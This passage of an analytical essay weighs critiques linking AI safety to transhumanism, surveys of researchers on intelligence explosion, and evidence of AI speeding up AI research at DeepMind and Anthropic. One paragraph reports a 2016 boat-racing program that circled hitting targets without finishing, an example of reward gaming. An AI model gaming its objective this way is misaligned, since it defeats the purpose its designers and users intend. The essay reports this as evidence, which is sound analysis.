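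Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that is equally serious whether or not AI researchers ever had contact with transhumanists. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints their claim that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but cannot properly test the safety of one as undefined as AGI.

Torres (2025) notes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Altman signed up with a company that hoped to preserve his brain for uploading, whereas Thiel said he would rather keep his body. Altman's decision shows that he took uploading seriously, but not that OpenAI's researchers were working towards it.

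### Do the people in the bundle agree?

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented, and once described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, according to Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Yudkowsky's former ally Thiel said in 2025 that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

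Brennan concedes that the people the label covers do have beliefs in common. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants can spread to the stars. American Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections that would have seemed remarkable in the Middle Ages, though they are political opponents. Torres thinks Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's camps have more or less identical visions of the future. That may be fair for the distant future, but the two camps would give a government opposite advice on whether to allow the next training run.

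The label becomes less useful when critics apply it too freely. In 2023 Gebru wrote that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had fully aligned himself with the bundle because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people such as Bostrom, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). If citing Bostrom is enough to make a scientist part of the bundle, then scientists who worry about AI are influenced by it almost by definition.

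Researchers can also reach the worry without these writers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race. The researchers already cared about safety, but anyone could repeat the experiment. It shows that a machine can satisfy its objective while defeating the purpose behind it, though not that a more capable machine would be catastrophic.

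A forecast can be true even if its author is offensive or has a religious motive. But the source matters when a forecast rests mainly on its author's judgement, because readers then have little else to judge it by.

### Was safety a disguise?

Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, and describes how its advocates changed their public case:

1. By the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarian optimism had become a liability. In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness instead.
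2. Advocates presented their favoured technologies as charitable causes that would save lives.
3. Bostrom and others then emphasised preventing human extinction.
4. Effective altruists attracted people with malaria nets and other aid for the poor, and introduced those who became more involved to the long-term future and AI.

The third step depends on Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space could lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. He still concluded that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should accept a very long delay to gain a little safety. If a space-faring civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of its future, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much.

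Gleiberman argues that this concern for safety protects the underlying goal, because advocates who admit the dangers first are harder to criticise. Bostrom did want superintelligence eventually, but he said publicly that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built it, and Yudkowsky's organisation kept "Singularity" in its name until 2013. Calling the movement a Trojan horse implies that it hid this goal, and the right evidence for that would be private letters or minutes.

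Gleiberman is more convincing about results. Warnings about superintelligence helped inspire OpenAI, and donors funded it partly in the hope of making AI safer. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, then set off a race to build larger models. The donors' money could have contributed to this race even if they didn't intend it to. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes how the community also spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prizes, which are ordinary ways to build a research field.

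### Shared assumptions

Fisher and Severini look for common assumptions as well as personal links. They find that Altman and Suleyman repeat Vinge's basic argument that computer hardware has improved exponentially, technology in general will do the same, and people will barely be able to understand or control the resulting change. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had already absorbed singularity thinking.

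That resemblance alone proves little, but Vinge's argument about competition is more distinctive. In 1993 he argued that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that nobody could risk holding back. In May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in a private email, which a lawsuit later made public, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Fisher and Severini warn that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who think AGI is inevitable have a reason to race.

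A rival explanation puts more weight on business, though belief and marketing can easily reinforce each other. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next stage of history, a framing that makes the commercial decisions behind it look inevitable. Altman's email suggests he privately believed something similar before he had a product to sell, though he was writing to a possible funder.

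### What did AI researchers say?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and issued an interim report that August. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. It suggested reassuring the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but also wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave. Horvitz chose the members and the report did not count their opinions, so the report cannot show how many researchers agreed.

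Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. Pueyo reports that the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of those asked responded, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the surveyors had run. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050 for the 50 per cent mark, ten years later than the whole sample. This supports Fisher and Severini's suspicion of bias, but the difference is modest and the group is small.

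In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group about the intelligence explosion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they report 2,778 replies from people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They asked some respondents to judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

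About three in ten thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, about a quarter gave it an even chance, and slightly under half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. When Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group in 2016, the figures were 29, 21 and 50 per cent. Opinion had hardly changed, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

The researchers were judging what would follow if AI did nearly all the work, not whether or when it would. Those with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had begun as a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Even so, the idea had clearly spread well beyond the transhumanists by then, and researchers were divided over it.

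### Has the singularity begun?

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge had used the singularity as a metaphor for a point beyond which nobody could see. But Altman went on to predict what AI would do in 2026 and 2027, and said the singularity would happen bit by bit. His version is much closer to the smooth curve that Moravec preferred.

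Altman also called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of self-improvement. There were real examples by then, though some were small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. People could also misjudge how much AI sped up their work. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

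The evidence for the feedback that Good's argument requires, in which AI helps improve AI, is now much stronger. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used the company's internal data to compare recent progress with that between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on tasks with a clear definition of success, and it attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

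A single doubling of the pace does not show that the feedback will keep accelerating growth. Suppose a model's ability on some measure used to double every eight months and now doubles every four. If the doubling time stays at four months, growth is faster but still exponential. If the doubling time keeps halving, growth becomes hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's calculation. Comparing two periods cannot distinguish these patterns, so METR would have to measure the pace repeatedly to see whether it kept rising. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could stop that rise.

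The argument in the 2023 survey concerned a tenfold increase in the pace of technological progress in general. METR found only a twofold increase, at one company and on one kind of task. Even there, the pace would still have to increase fivefold to reach ten times the old rate.

Anthropic drew a similar line between observation and expectation in its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. The company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not because of what it had observed from current ones. METR had already concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the difference, because Anthropic removed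 most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster.
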